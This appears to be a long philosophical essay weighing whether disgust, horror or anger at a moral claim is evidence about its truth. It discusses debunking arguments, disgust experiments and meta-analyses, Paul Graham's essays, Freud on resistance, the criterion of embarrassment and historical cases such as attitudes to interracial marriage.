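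### Debunking arguments

Kelly's is one of several debunking arguments, which try to show that a belief is unjustified by tracing it to a cause that has nothing to do with its truth. Kumar and May give their general form, where B is a class of moral beliefs and P is a process that produces beliefs:

1. B rests mainly on P.
2. P is epistemically defective, for instance because it is unreliable or insensitive to evidence.
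3. Therefore, B is unjustified.

Psychologists can supply evidence for the first premise, but the second also requires a judgement about what is morally relevant. Suppose racial bias leads jurors to think black defendants more blameworthy. To debunk the jurors' beliefs, a critic needs evidence of the bias and the premise that race is irrelevant to blame, which no experiment could establish. Likewise, Kelly has to assume that signs of disease have no bearing on whether an act is wrong. That is plausible for most acts, but not for fouling a village well, which can spread disease.

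In everyday speech, debunking astrology means using its failed predictions to show that it is false. A debunking argument of Kumar and May's kind challenges only a person's grounds for a belief. Richard Joyce, who offers such an argument against moral beliefs in general, compares them to a belief about history that someone acquired by swallowing a pill. Someone who discovered this would have no reason to keep the belief, but it might still be true, since the pill would have produced it whether or not it was true.

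Horror at doctrine D lowered Ruth's confidence in it from 50% to 33%. If a debunker convinces her that true and false doctrines horrify her equally often, she should return to 50%. Going up to 67% would be a mistake, because learning that her horror was bad evidence against D doesn't give her good evidence that D is true.

Kumar and May allow that debunking one belief can indirectly support another that conflicts with it. Suppose Ruth had dismissed a strong argument for D only because D horrified her. Once she stops trusting her horror, she should reconsider the argument, and the argument itself may raise her confidence in D well above 50%.

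A debunker also has to show that the belief rests mainly on the defective process. If the process is a minor influence, exposing it may lower a person's confidence a little but still leave her belief justified. So Kelly's conclusion matters for a given moral belief only if disgust contributes a good deal to it.

### People who cannot give their reasons

Much of the case that feelings produce moral judgements comes from people who condemn something but cannot say why. Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) told 360 adults and children in Brazil and the United States about offensive but seemingly harmless acts, such as eating a dog that had already died, or having sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it. Many participants treated such acts as moral wrongs and not just breaches of convention, and those who were more bothered by the acts judged them more harshly. When asked to justify their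 judgements, participants tended to look for a victim, and the interviewer reminded them that the story had none. May writes that this often left them confident of their judgement but unable to explain it. Haidt calls this moral dumbfounding, and concludes that emotion largely determines the initial judgement and that most moral reasoning is rationalisation after the fact.

The study is weak evidence that disgust produces moral judgements because the researchers did not manipulate disgust or measure it directly. They asked participants how much the acts bothered them, and an act may bother people because they think it is wrong.

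People can also have reasons they cannot state. English speakers immediately recognize that Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical, although most could not say which rules it follows. May points out that moral judgement may work similarly, in which case being unable to explain a judgement does not show that it comes from disgust or that it is mistaken.

Some dumbfounded people may have ordinary reasons for their judgment. In the best-known story, adult siblings Julie and Mark have sex once, using protection, and their relationship does not suffer. Kumar and May cite work by Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) as evidence that most participants do not accept that an act like this is harmless. A participant who doubts that the act was harmless has a reason to condemn the siblings. An interviewer who tells her to assume no harm stops her from using that reason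 but does not show that she lacks it. Peter Railton suggests that even someone who accepts the story may be responding to the harm that incest regularly does, which Julie and Mark avoided by luck. Similarly, we condemn a man who drives drunk even if he hits nobody.

If participants condemn Julie and Mark because they think incest is dangerous, their revulsion may be a by-product of that judgement, as May supposes. The case would then give Kelly no example of a judgement that rests on disgust, and it would be a problem for Kelly's critics only if they wanted to rely on the revulsion itself.

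### Experiments with incidental disgust

To test whether disgust changes moral judgements, experimenters usually induce incidental disgust, which has nothing to do with the matter people are judging. Landy and Goodwin explain that psychologists chose disgust over anger because anger generally involves the thought that someone has done wrong, whereas a bad smell can disgust a person who isn't thinking about morality.

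Wheatley and Haidt (2005) hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read one ordinary word, either "take" or "often". The participants then judged the characters in short stories, including a man who has a sexual relationship with his second cousin, a politician who condemns corruption while taking bribes, and a student who takes library books without checking them out. Participants rated the behaviour as more immoral in the half of the stories that contained their trigger word.

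Schnall, Haidt, Clore and Jordan (2008) tried four ways of inducing disgust. They released a commercial "fart spray" near some participants and sat others at a filthy desk. They asked others to write about a disgusting experience or showed them a scene from the film *Trainspotting* in which a drug addict searches a revolting toilet. Participants who smelled the spray judged various acts more harshly than those who did not. The other three methods had this effect only on people who pay a lot of attention to their bodily sensations.

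Landy and Goodwin collected every experiment of this kind they could find, published or not, for a total of 51 studies and 5,102 participants. They measured effect size with Cohen's d, which is the difference between the average judgements of the disgusted and undisgusted groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual judgements vary.

| Studies | Number of studies | Average effect (d) | 95% confidence interval |
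|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of moral violations, all studies | 50 | 0.11 | 0.04 to 0.19 |
| Published studies only | 31 | 0.17 | 0.07 to 0.27 |
| Unpublished studies only | 19 | 0.03 | −0.09 to 0.16 |
| Published studies, after correcting for publication bias | 31, plus 10 estimated | −0.01 | −0.12 to 0.10 |
| Judgements of acts that are not moral violations | 13 | 0.21 | 0.05 to 0.37 |

An effect of 0.11 is very small. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen disgusted participant would judge more harshly than a randomly chosen undisgusted one about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if disgust made no difference. The true effect may be even smaller. The published studies found larger effects than the unpublished ones, which suggests that studies finding little or no effect tended not to be published. When Landy and Goodwin used a standard method to estimate what the missing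 studies would have found, the effect disappeared.

Some of the methods also produced reactions other than disgust. Someone sitting at a greasy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter for not cleaning it, and someone watching *Trainspotting* may disapprove of the addict. Landy and Goodwin therefore treat 0.11 as an upper limit on the effect of disgust.

Disgusting tastes and smells were a promising exception in their results, with larger effects than pictures or memories. Much of the evidence for taste came from Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz (2011), who gave participants a bitter herbal drink, fruit punch or water and then asked them to judge six of Wheatley and Haidt's stories. The bitter drink made judgements much harsher, with a d of 1.09 compared with water and 1.22 compared with punch, but the experiment had only 57 participants.

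*Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment* (Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, 2020) reported eleven repetitions of this experiment with 1,137 participants at eight universities in the United States and Europe. Participants rated the bitter drink 5.84 out of 7 for disgust on average. On a scale of wrongness from 0 to 100, their average judgements were 70.65 after the bitter drink, 68.94 after water and 71.29 after punch. One analysis found a statistically significant difference between the bitter drink and water, and the difference was larger among participants who had not guessed the purpose of the experiment. But those participants were just as harsh after the pleasant, sweet punch, which should not have happened if disgust were responsible.

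Psychologists have also asked whether easily disgusted people make harsher moral judgements. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined 512 estimates from 72,443 participants and found a correlation of 0.23, so differences in disgust sensitivity account for about 5% of the variation in moral severity. This result is much firmer than those from the laboratory, but it does not show which causes which. As Landy and Goodwin observe, a person who is strict about other people's conduct may notice more unwashed bodies and dog mess, and so be disgusted more often. Landy and Piazza argue in *Re-evaluating Moral Disgust* that the link is not special to disgust, because sensitivity to many kinds of feeling predicts extreme judgements on many subjects, which may mean that some people simply react strongly to things.

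*Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (2025) describes the debate as unresolved, including the question of whether wrongdoing provokes physical disgust at all or people only use the word figuratively. But the claim that a passing feeling of disgust has a large effect on moral judgement now has very little experimental support.

### Severity and verdict

May accepts, for the sake of argument, that incidental disgust affects moral judgements, but he points out that it makes them only slightly more severe and rarely, if ever, turns "permissible" into "wrong". In one of Wheatley and Haidt's comparisons, the average rating rose from 2.7 to 14 on a 100-point scale. The rise was statistically significant, but both averages are close to the end marked "not at all morally wrong". Similarly, a bad mood may make you think a little worse of Jones, but if you would think him a jerk in any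 mood, your mood isn't the reason you think so.

May compares the influence of disgust to what linguists call a performance error, in which a person's response fails to reflect what she understands. "The salmon that the man that the dog chased smoked fell" sounds ungrammatical to most English speakers, but many linguists think it is grammatical and merely overloads the listener's memory. Fatigue can affect moral judgement in much the same way. People also judge wrongdoing a little less severely when the story is easier to read, though nobody thinks that clear type gives them moral insight. May argues that disgust, too, interferes with moral judgement from outside, and so cannot express the deep wisdom Kass attributes to it.

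An experiment by Fiery Cushman (2008) shows a large influence on moral judgment. In one of his stories, Jenny is welding two pieces of metal with a partner. Cushman varied whether she wanted to burn her partner's hand, whether she believed the welding would burn it, and whether it did. Changing her beliefs and desires moved the average rating of her act from near one end of the scale to near the other.

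May's argument has a gap, because an average does not show how many people changed their verdict. If one participant in seven had moved from about 3 to about 80 and the rest had not moved, the average would also have risen from about 3 to about 14. Landy and Goodwin's figure of 0.21 for innocent acts is another reason for caution, though it comes from only 13 studies, and the unpublished ones found no reliable effect. So a few people may sometimes condemn an innocent act because they feel sick. Kass needs something much more common, since he appeals to a repugnance that most of humanity shares.

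May's conclusion is also awkward for Kelly. If disgust hardly affects what people think of cloning, their opposition does not rest on it, and tracing the origins of disgust cannot debunk that opposition. Kumar and May think that debunkers often face a dilemma, because the clearly defective influences they identify, such as a bad smell, turn out to be minor, while the major ones, such as concern about harm, turn out to be legitimate. May therefore allows that an intuition a person cannot put into words may justify her in opposing cloning, but he denies that disgust does.

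### Disgust at the doctrine itself

All these experiments concern disgust caused by something other than what is being judged. A cook who has just eaten a salted peanut may misjudge her soup slightly. The size of her mistake shows how well she allows for the peanut, but very little about whether she judges the soup by taste. Likewise, people may largely ignore disgust caused by a dirty desk and still rely heavily on their disgust at the thing they are judging.

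Schnall and her colleagues found some evidence that people discount disgust when its source is obvious. In a pilot study, participants plunged an arm into a gooey substance, and this had no effect on their moral judgements. The researchers suggested that the participants knew why they felt disgusted and set the feeling aside. This explanation is convenient for the researchers, and it does not fit the taste study by Eskine and his colleagues, in which the source of the disgust was just as plain. But because it may be right, we cannot infer that all disgust has a weak influence on moral judgement from the fact that incidental disgust does. Kumar and May grant that disgust at the matter being judged may influence moral belief much more strongly. They add that such disgust is not, in general, a defective basis for belief when it carries morally relevant information.

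The experimenters also asked people how wrong particular acts were, not whether a general claim was true. They mostly studied disgust, whereas a doctrine such as "states may execute murderers" is more likely to provoke horror or indignation. May says there are too few experiments on other emotions to extend his conclusion to them. Ruth's horror might therefore still influence her view of capital punishment considerably, and we would still not know whether that influence was a good one.

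### Disgust at social contagion

Alexandra Plakias suggests that disgust, which originally helped people avoid infection, now has a similar social use: helping them avoid bad behaviour and attitudes that are liable to spread. On this view disgust presents a thing as contagious and harmful, so it can be correct or incorrect. When it is correct, it has detected something morally important.

Fischer, in *Disgust as Heuristic*, doubts that disgust tracks social contagion. Plenty of bad behaviour spreads easily without disgusting anyone, such as hiding tips from the tax office, taking office supplies home or passing on gossip after promising to keep it secret. Conversely, some of the most disgusting acts would not spread even if people felt no disgust. Fischer mentions a German man who advertised for someone willing to be killed and eaten, and found a volunteer. Few people need disgust to stop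 them from copying either man. Nor does contagion explain much of the wrongness of very disgusting crimes. A brutal rape and murder would be just as wrong if nobody were ever tempted to imitate it, because what makes it wrong is what the killer does to the victim.

Plakias's idea suits doctrines better than acts, because people spread doctrines by teaching them. Someone who recoils from a racist pamphlet may well be afraid that others will believe it. But a doctrine's power to spread is poor evidence that it is false, since true doctrines spread too. Plakias herself says that contagion is neither good nor bad, and that whether an act is really immoral is a question for ethics. Disgust at a contagious doctrine might therefore warn us that it will win converts, but we would need other evidence to judge whether it is true.

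### Disgust as a rule of thumb

Fischer agrees with Plakias that disgust can sometimes justify a moral belief, but does not think it has to track any moral property. He proposes that disgust prompts people, usually without their noticing, to apply a rule: a disgusting act is morally wrong if it is also something "we wouldn't do", where "we" means the person's community. Cleaning toilets is disgusting, but people in the community do it, so nobody should conclude that it is wrong. People can use such a rule without knowing why it works, just as they can read crossed arms as a sign that a listener is unreceptive without having a theory of posture.

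Fischer thinks disgust of this kind shows that someone has broken a norm that defines the community. Whether the act is wrong depends on whether there are good reasons for the norm. A person may assume there are such reasons until she learns otherwise, since others have probably thought about the matter more than she has.

The rule can therefore be trustworthy on some subjects and not on others. Fischer imagines a man, Steve, who feels disgust at gay sex but finds that neither he nor anyone in his community has a good argument against it. When the same thing happens with several other sexual practices, Steve should stop trusting his disgust about sex. But he also feels disgust at dog fighting and factory farming, and finds excellent reasons to condemn both. If he then feels disgust at how even a good family farm kills its animals, he may trust the feeling for a while before he can say what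 is wrong. If he repeatedly fails to find a reason, he will lose this justification too.

This is a sensible account of how to treat disgust that has been right before. It answers Kelly, because a rule can be useful whatever its origin. But on this account, disgust is reliable mostly because the community's norms are good. Where they are, disgust at breaking them will usually be right, but a person who knew they were good could consult them directly. Steve's disgust adds something only where it picks out wrongs the norms don't clearly cover.

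Fischer's rule is about acts, and it is less reliable when people extend it to doctrines. The natural extension would be "if a doctrine is disgusting, and we wouldn't teach it, then it is false". But a community does not teach doctrines that challenge its own norms, whether they come from a crank or a reformer. People who rely on the rule will be suspicious of both, and can tell them apart only by examining the disputed norm. Disgust that marks a group's boundary is least useful when a member asks whether the boundary is in the right place.

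### Judgements a person has not noticed making

May's argument that disgust adds nothing to a judgement works only if the person has already taken that judgement into account, but people may not know that they have made a judgement. Railton thinks that feelings can express "implicit knowledge" that people cannot readily bring to mind. Suppose Ruth reads a proposal to deter desertion by imprisoning deserters' parents, and it horrifies her before she has formed any opinion about it. When she thinks it over, she realises that she objects to punishing innocent people to influence someone else. She had been making this judgement all along, and her horror drew her attention to it.

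Horror of this kind avoids both halves of the dilemma. It comes from a judgement that was missing from the considerations she could state, so it gives her new information. A fear of infection doesn't cause it either. Once she has identified the judgement, though, she should count that as evidence and stop counting the horror.

Revulsion may feel the same to Ruth whatever its source. Suppose she is revolted by 80% of false doctrines and 40% of true ones. Some of this is a response to mere strangeness or foulness, which revolts her in 30% of doctrines, whether true or false. The rest comes from moral judgements she has not noticed, which make her revolted by another 50% of false doctrines and another 10% of true ones.

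| Source of Ruth's revulsion | How often, if D is true | How often, if D is false | Bayes factor | Confidence in D, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangeness or foulness | 30% | 30% | 1 | 50% |
| An unnoticed judgement | 10% | 50% | 0.2 | 17% |
| She cannot tell which | 40% | 80% | 0.5 | 33% |

On these invented figures, Kelly is right about the revulsion in the top row, and May is right that the evidence in the second row comes from the judgement. Ruth should still lower her confidence in D to 33% while she does not know which kind of revulsion she has. If she finds the judgement, she should lower it further, to 17%. If she looks carefully and finds nothing, she should move back towards 50%, by an amount that depends on how often she overlooks a judgement that is there. Someone who is good at explaining herself should move most of the way, while someone who has often found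 her reasons only weeks later should move less.

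## The case that revulsion is a sign of truth

Someone may recoil from a doctrine because of a judgement they haven't noticed making. They may have judged that the doctrine is wrong, but they may instead half suspect that it is true and not want it to be. If this second case is common enough, true doctrines will revolt people more often than false ones do, and revulsion will be evidence that a doctrine is true.

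### Graham's argument from anger

The programmer and essayist Paul Graham (2004) argues in *What You Can't Say* that every period has had moral fashions, that ours must have them too, and that some opinions people now punish are therefore probably correct. To find them, he suggests looking at what gets people into trouble. Someone who says that 2 + 2 is 5 gets into no trouble, because listeners treat the statement as a joke or a sign of insanity. The statements that make people angry, he writes, are "the ones they worry might be believed", and he suspects that the ones that make them angriest are "those they worry might be true". His example is Galileo, whose claim that the earth goes round the sun got him into trouble with the church, which knew it would set people thinking.

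Graham claims only that people should ask whether each unsayable opinion might be true, and that visitors from the future would probably agree with some of them. He does not think anger at a statement proves it true, and he agreed with a reader who pointed out that being unsayable doesn't make something true.

His argument confuses the worry that a claim is true with the worry that other people will believe it. In 1348 and 1349, people across Europe accused Jews of causing the plague by poisoning wells, and killed thousands of them. Jews had every reason to be angry and frightened, without suspecting that the accusation was true, because other people might believe it.

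### What makes people angry at a claim

If people are angriest at claims they fear are true, they should be calmer about claims they are sure are false. Molnar and Loewenstein (2026) found the opposite in four studies with 2,027 American adults. In one, participants read about a neighbour who believed that a politician was corrupt. Everyone read the same facts, but the researchers described the neighbour's belief to some participants as different and to others as incorrect. The second group was substantially more disturbed. The two researchers also report in *The misery of misbelief* (2026) that the more confident participants were that someone else's belief was false, the stronger their negative feelings were.

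The University of Michigan's *The false and the furious* offers explanations that do not involve secret doubt. False beliefs can lead to bad decisions that hurt other people. They can also threaten a person's sense of sharing a reality with everyone else, and make the believer look biased or irrational. The evidence is limited because participants reported their own feelings about remembered or imaginary disagreements, as PsyPost's *People are far more disturbed by someone who is wrong* notes. Graham could also reply that some people who say they are sure are hiding a doubt, even from themselves. But if he counts both doubt and confidence as signs of worry, no participant's answer could be evidence against his view.

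A study of real arguments points the same way. X, formerly Twitter, lets users write notes explaining why a post is misleading, and displays a note once enough other users rate it helpful. Chuai, Lenzini and colleagues (2024), in *Community Fact-Checks Trigger Moral Outrage in Replies to Misleading Posts*, compared 2.2 million replies to 1,841 posts, written before and after a note appeared. Afterwards, anger rose by 13.2%, disgust by 4.7% and moral outrage, measured by combining anger and disgust, by 16.0%. If people had been angry because they feared a post was true, a note showing that it was misleading should have calmed them. Some may have been angry at the note instead, though the researchers' checks suggest that most replies addressed the post or its author.

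Graham's suspicion has some experimental support. *When in Doubt, Shout!* reports three experiments in which people whose confidence in a closely held belief had been undermined put more effort into advocating it than people whose confidence was intact. So a person may argue fiercely because he has doubts. But the experimenters caused these doubts, and could presumably have caused them about a true belief as well as a false one. A heckler's anger is evidence that the speaker is right only if the heckler is more likely to doubt his beliefs when they are false, and more likely to get angry when he has doubts.

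### How many angering claims are true

Whatever causes the anger, its value as evidence depends on how often true claims provoke it compared with false ones. Graham contrasts claims that anger people with claims like 2 + 2 is 5, but almost any disputed claim is more likely to be true than that.

Suppose, using invented figures, that people in some century make 10,000 unorthodox claims. Of these, 8,000 are absurd. All of the absurd claims are false, and they anger nobody. People take the other 2,000 seriously, and 500 of those are true. One in five of the true claims (100) causes anger. Of the 1,500 serious false claims, 1,200 are ordinary mistakes, and one in five of these (240) also causes anger. The other 300 are slanders like the story about the wells, and 70% of them (210) cause anger.

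| Claims | True | False | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All unorthodox claims | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |
| Claims people take seriously | 500 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Claims that cause anger | 100 | 450 | 18% |
| Claims that cause anger and that people later remember | 80 | 45 | 64% |

Among all 10,000 claims, anger raises the probability that a claim is true from 5% to 18%, a Bayes factor of about 4, but only because nobody gets angry at the absurd claims. Someone who already knows that people take a claim seriously gives it a 25% probability of being true, and for her the anger is weak evidence against it, with a factor of 0.67. If the slanders caused no more anger than ordinary mistakes, the factor would be 1 and she would stay at 25%. Anger can therefore show that people take a claim seriously, but it doesn't make the claim more likely to be true than other claims they take seriously.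 Usually she will already know that people take it seriously, because somebody is defending it in earnest.

The bottom row shows why history seems to favour Graham. He says his rule of thumb works well on the past, since many statements that got people into trouble now seem harmless. But people remember Galileo's trouble largely because he was right, and they have forgotten most of those who caused as much anger and were wrong. If later generations remember 80 of the 100 true claims and only 45 of the 450 false ones, most of the remembered claims will be true, though most of the claims that caused anger were false. A statement can also come to seem harmless without anyone concluding that it is true. In many countries people can now deny the Trinity without risk, mainly because the authorities no longer punish that kind of opinion.

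News stories give a rough idea of whether anger goes with truth or falsehood among claims that people take seriously. *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online* (McLoughlin, Brady et al., 2024) compared Twitter replies to links from trustworthy sources and from sources of misinformation. In four studies, the odds that a reply contained outrage were on average 1.86 times as high for misinformation. If a fifth of replies to trustworthy sources contained outrage, for example, about 32% of replies to the others would, and an outraged reply would be evidence against the source being trustworthy, with a Bayes factor of about 0.63. However, the paper mostly classified sources, not individual claims, and a reader who is outraged at a report of bribery may be angry at the politician and not at the report. *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) compared individual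 stories. False stories inspired fear, disgust and surprise in replies, while true ones inspired anticipation, sadness, joy and trust. News stories aren't doctrines, but these results don't support the idea that disgust is a sign of truth.

The astronomer Carl Sagan had an answer to people who take ridicule as a sign of genius. People laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, he wrote, but "they also laughed at Bozo the clown" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Bozo Quotes*). A physicist's blog post, *They laughed at Galileo* (2008), adds that scientists almost never ridicule an idea that turns out to be right, and offers continental drift as perhaps the only modern example. Graham has a partial answer to Sagan, since on his account people laugh at Bozo but get angry at Galileo. But people also get angry at slanderers, so anger is no better than laughter at identifying people like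 Galileo.

### Why the same claim can cause anger or none

Graham's own explanation of taboos weakens the inference from anger to truth. He points out that Copernicus got into no trouble for saying in 1543 that the earth moves, and even dedicated his book to the pope. The claim was no truer in 1633, when the church tried Galileo, but by then the church was in the middle of the Counter-Reformation and much more worried about unorthodox ideas. Graham's later essay *Heresy* (2022) observes that people apply labels for forbidden opinions "regardless of their truth or falsity", and that whether a statement gets such a label often depends on who made it. If that is right, the label has a Bayes factor of 1, meaning it is evidence neither for nor against the statement.

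He also suggests looking for ideas that our society forbids but that people in many other times and places considered harmless. He thinks we may be mistaken about these. The doctrine that some people may own others easily meets this condition.

Graham's advice is a better guide to what to investigate than to what to believe. People seldom examine an opinion that could get them fired, so a true opinion of that kind may go undiscovered for longer than a respectable one. Whether to believe such an opinion still depends on what people find when they examine it.

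He also thinks that many heretical thoughts are already half formed in people's minds. He draws an analogy to a 1989 study of radiologists searching chest images for lung cancer, whose eyes had usually paused at a lesion even when they failed to report it. We can't tell how strongly a pause indicated a lesion without also knowing how often their eyes paused at healthy tissue. Still, if people can register a truth without admitting it, their hostility might sometimes reveal it.

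### Freud on resistance

Sigmund Freud had a theory of how this could happen. Psychoanalysis, the treatment he founded, tries to recover memories that a patient has repressed, or pushed out of consciousness. The analyst pieces together part of the patient's forgotten history and tells him about it, which Freud called offering a construction. For example, the analyst might tell a patient that as a small child he thought he had his mother to himself, until a new baby arrived and disillusioned him. Freud thought patients unconsciously resist recovering such memories, so an indignant "No" may come from this resistance rather than from the construction being false.

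In *Constructions in Analysis* (1937), Freud answers a critic who had accused analysts of playing "Heads I win, tails you lose". On this charge, the analyst takes a patient's agreement as confirmation, and takes an objection as resistance, which also counts as confirmation. If patients could react only in these two ways, their reactions would give such an analyst no evidence, just as horror and calm give none to the preacher and the heretic, who let neither count against them.

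Freud, however, says that a wrong construction usually leaves the patient untouched, so that the patient answers neither "Yes" nor "No". An analyst could therefore coherently count both "Yes" and "No" in his favour, provided that he counted indifference against himself. Suppose that correct constructions lead to agreement 40% of the time, objection 40% and indifference 20%, while wrong ones lead to agreement 20% of the time, objection 20% and indifference 60%. Agreement and objection would then each have a Bayes factor of 2, and indifference would have a factor of one third.

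Freud claims less than this for a "No". He says that it occasionally expresses legitimate dissent but more often resistance, which may be a reaction to the construction or may equally have some other cause. A "No" is therefore "no evidence of the correctness of a construction", though it is compatible with a correct one. He does not accept a plain "Yes" either, because a patient may give it to avoid going further. He gives it weight only if the patient then produces new memories that complete the construction. Anyone who cites Freud to show that an indignant denial confirms an accusation therefore contradicts what he wrote.

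He is less careful elsewhere. He says that the only safe interpretation of a "No" is that the construction is incomplete, but he has already said that every construction is incomplete, so he learns nothing new from the "No". He also treats certain remarks, such as "I should never have thought that", as reliable signs that the analyst is right, without saying how often patients make them in response to wrong constructions. He allows that indifference may only mean that the reaction is postponed, and he would admit a mistake if nothing further developed, but he doesn't say how long an analyst should wait.

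Freud does once treat distress as evidence of truth. In patients with a strong sense of guilt or need to suffer, he says, a wrong construction changes nothing, while a correct one makes their symptoms unmistakably worse. If so, a bad reaction from such a patient would count in favour of a construction. But to establish this, he would need an independent way of knowing which constructions were correct. He relies on the later course of the analysis, which the same analyst conducts, and he admits that patients often end up convinced of a construction without remembering the events. He thinks people have greatly exaggerated the danger that an analyst might talk a patient into a construction.

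Experiments on accusation cast doubt on the assumption that false claims don't upset people. *Anger Damns the Innocent*, a 2021 paper by Katy DeCelles and her colleagues, includes a study in which participants did an easy or a difficult editing task. The researchers then accused all of them of not following the instructions and said they might withhold a two-dollar bonus. The falsely accused reported being angrier than the rightly accused. Observers assume the reverse. In another study, which DeCelles describes in an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, participants thought a man accused of robbery was guiltier if he reacted angrily than if he reacted calmly, and guiltiest if he was silent. DeCelles cautions that the accused were angry because they believed they were innocent, which is not the same as being innocent. But the accused in these studies generally had a better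 idea of whether the claim was true than most people who hear a doctrine do, and false accusations still made them angrier than true ones.

Freud's theory also applies only to claims about the patient. He thought forgotten events survive in the patient's mind, so whether a construction is true could affect how the patient reacts to it. Ruth has no forgotten memory of whether most people are damned. Some doctrines do make claims about the people who hear them. A factory owner who has avoided reading the reports on his waste may be furious when a neighbour says he is poisoning the river, partly because he suspects the reports would confirm it. But an owner with a clean factory would probably be furious too, and the reports are much better evidence than either owner's anger.

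### The argument from reluctance

Some people believe a doctrine that revolts them, as John Calvin and C. S. Lewis did with doctrines about hell. Such believers can seem especially credible because their belief is plainly not wishful thinking.

The ancestor of this argument concerns things that are hard to believe, and Aristotle's *Rhetoric* lists it among the arguments a speaker can use. Aristotle says people believe things because they are facts or because they are probable. If people believe something incredible, probability can't be the reason, so it must be true. His example is Androcles of Pitthus, whose audience tried to shout him down when he said the laws needed a law to correct them. Androcles answered that fish need salt, although they grow up in salt water, and that olive-cakes need oil, although olives produce it.

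Aristotle's list of causes is too short. People also believe incredible things because their parents taught them to, or because they are afraid not to. Sounding odd doesn't support Androcles' examples, either. His audience could accept that fish need salt because they knew that fish spoils without it. In the next chapter, Aristotle rejects the similar argument that what is improbable is probable because improbable things do happen.

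Biblical scholars use a more careful version, the criterion of embarrassment, to decide which stories about Jesus are historical. John Meier, one of its main proponents, applied it to material that "would have embarrassed or created difficulty for the early Church" (quoted in Bible Odyssey's *Criterion of Embarrassment*). Christians were unlikely to invent such material, so it probably records something that happened. Meier's *The Present State of the Third Quest for the Historical Jesus* (1999) says the case for Jesus' baptism by John the Baptist rests largely on this criterion. The story was awkward because John baptised people who repented of their sins, and Christians held that Jesus had none. According to Vridar's *The Criterion of Embarrassment* (2018), the theologian Edward Schillebeeckx reported a similar argument about Jesus' execution and about Jesus' question "Why do you call me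 good?"

A gospel writer's report of an embarrassing event could be stronger evidence than his report of a flattering one, even if he is less likely to report the embarrassing event whether or not it happened. Suppose, again with invented figures, that he would include a flattering event 90% of the time if it had happened and make it up 30% of the time if it had not. His report of it has a Bayes factor of 3. Suppose also that he would include an embarrassing event 30% of the time if it had happened and make it up 1% of the time if it had not. His report of that event has a Bayes factor of 30.

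The higher figure applies only if the story embarrassed the person who might have invented it. In Mark's gospel, Jesus heals a blind man at Bethsaida using saliva, and the man at first sees people who look like walking trees. Scholars have thought the story embarrassing because Jesus seems to rely on magic and does not succeed at once. But Bible Odyssey explains that Mark seems to have valued it as a picture of the disciples' imperfect understanding. A blog post at Vridar (2010) objects that Meier imagines a single church that recorded events faithfully and later came to regret some of them. If early Christians differed among themselves, one group could have invented a story that embarrassed only another. A writer's embarrassment is therefore good evidence that he did not invent the story, but someone else may have.

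The argument is even weaker when people apply it to doctrines. Suppose Martin is horrified by the doctrine that states may never execute murderers but comes to accept it. His conversion is better evidence for the doctrine than the conversion of someone who had always found it attractive, because wishful thinking can't explain his change of mind. Martin has probably come across a strong argument. But his horror only rules out one explanation of his belief and does not itself support the doctrine.

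Once Martin tells Ruth his reasons, she can judge them for herself. A good argument would be just as good coming from a man who liked its conclusion. If he gave in because his wife's family would not otherwise speak to him, his reluctance is equally sincere but doesn't support the doctrine. Given his reasons, he would feel the same horror whether the doctrine was true or false, so his horror adds no evidence either way (its Bayes factor is 1). Historians can't go back and look at the baptism, so they have to rely on what they can infer about the witnesses.

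Copernicus is a good example of a reluctant believer in a factual doctrine. According to Graham, he found it hard to believe that the earth moved, but had to accept it because nothing else made the numbers come out right. An astronomer who has checked the numbers can ignore his reluctance. Someone who cannot follow the mathematics may reasonably treat it as some evidence for the doctrine, but only if she has reason to think it is genuine. Reluctance can be feigned, as when a preacher gains a reputation for honesty by professing reluctance to teach a harsh doctrine that his congregation expects to hear.

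Similar reasoning applies to other people's horror. If a thousand people reject D, and their horror would have led them to reject it however good the arguments for it were, Ruth should give their consensus very little weight. But, as with her own discredited horror, this is no reason to be more confident in D than she was at the start.

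## When revulsion has been right, when wrong, and how to tell

Nobody can replace Ruth's invented 80% and 40% with real rates, but there are many past cases in which almost everyone now agrees that people's revulsion was right, or that it was wrong.

### Disgust at marriages and at peoples

In 1958 Gallup first asked Americans whether they approved of marriage between black and white people, and 4% did. According to Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021), approval had reached only 20% by 1968, a year after the Supreme Court legalised such marriages nationwide. It did not pass half until 1997, when it rose from 48% to 64%. It was 87% in 2013 and 94% in 2021. Gallup asked about approval, not revulsion, so some of those who disapproved may have felt only unease. But Caplan's list of things that once repelled people includes interracial marriage, and The American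 Prospect's *From Disgust to Humanity*, a review of a book by the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, names intermarried couples among the usual targets of disgust.

Nussbaum has written extensively about such cases. Her *Hiding from Humanity* (2004) opens a chapter on disgust with a passage in which Hitler compares a Jew to a maggot in a rotting body. An article on her work in *The Jewish Chronicle* gives a later example from Rwanda, where Hutu extremists called the Tutsi cockroaches before the genocide.

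She explains such disgust by people's discomfort at being animals that smell, decay and die. They recoil from reminders of this and attribute the same foulness to some group, such as Jews, women, gay men or the lower castes in India, which lets them feel further from their own animality. In *Discussing Disgust*, Sanchez's interview with her about the book for the magazine *Reason*, she said that campaigners for a Colorado law against gay rights had claimed that gay men ate faeces and drank raw blood. She also said that several men who had killed a gay man got the charge reduced to manslaughter by pleading disgust at his advances.

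Nussbaum accepts that disgust is a useful guide to spoiled milk, but she told The Nation's *Back Talk* that it is "unusually unreliable as emotions go". She trusts some other emotions, anger in particular. A mother whose child has been murdered can tell other people why she is angry, and if they accept her reasons they will share her anger. Someone who finds gay men disgusting has no such reasons to offer.

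Her theory about animality is hard to test, but the cases count against disgust just as strongly without it. They count most against disgust at what someone is, or at what his body is like, because that disgust needs no information about anything he has done. Someone disgusted by a doctor who sells his patients' medicine, by contrast, can give reasons as good as any angry person's. Sanchez asked her whether a liberal society might want its citizens to feel disgust at racism. She replied that moral disgust often hides the cruder kind, and that even when it doesn't, it makes people want to run away from a problem. When American politicians disgust her, for example, she daydreams about moving to Finland. The wish to run away is a good objection to disgust as a political motive, but a person who wants to run away from a doctrine may still be right that it is false.

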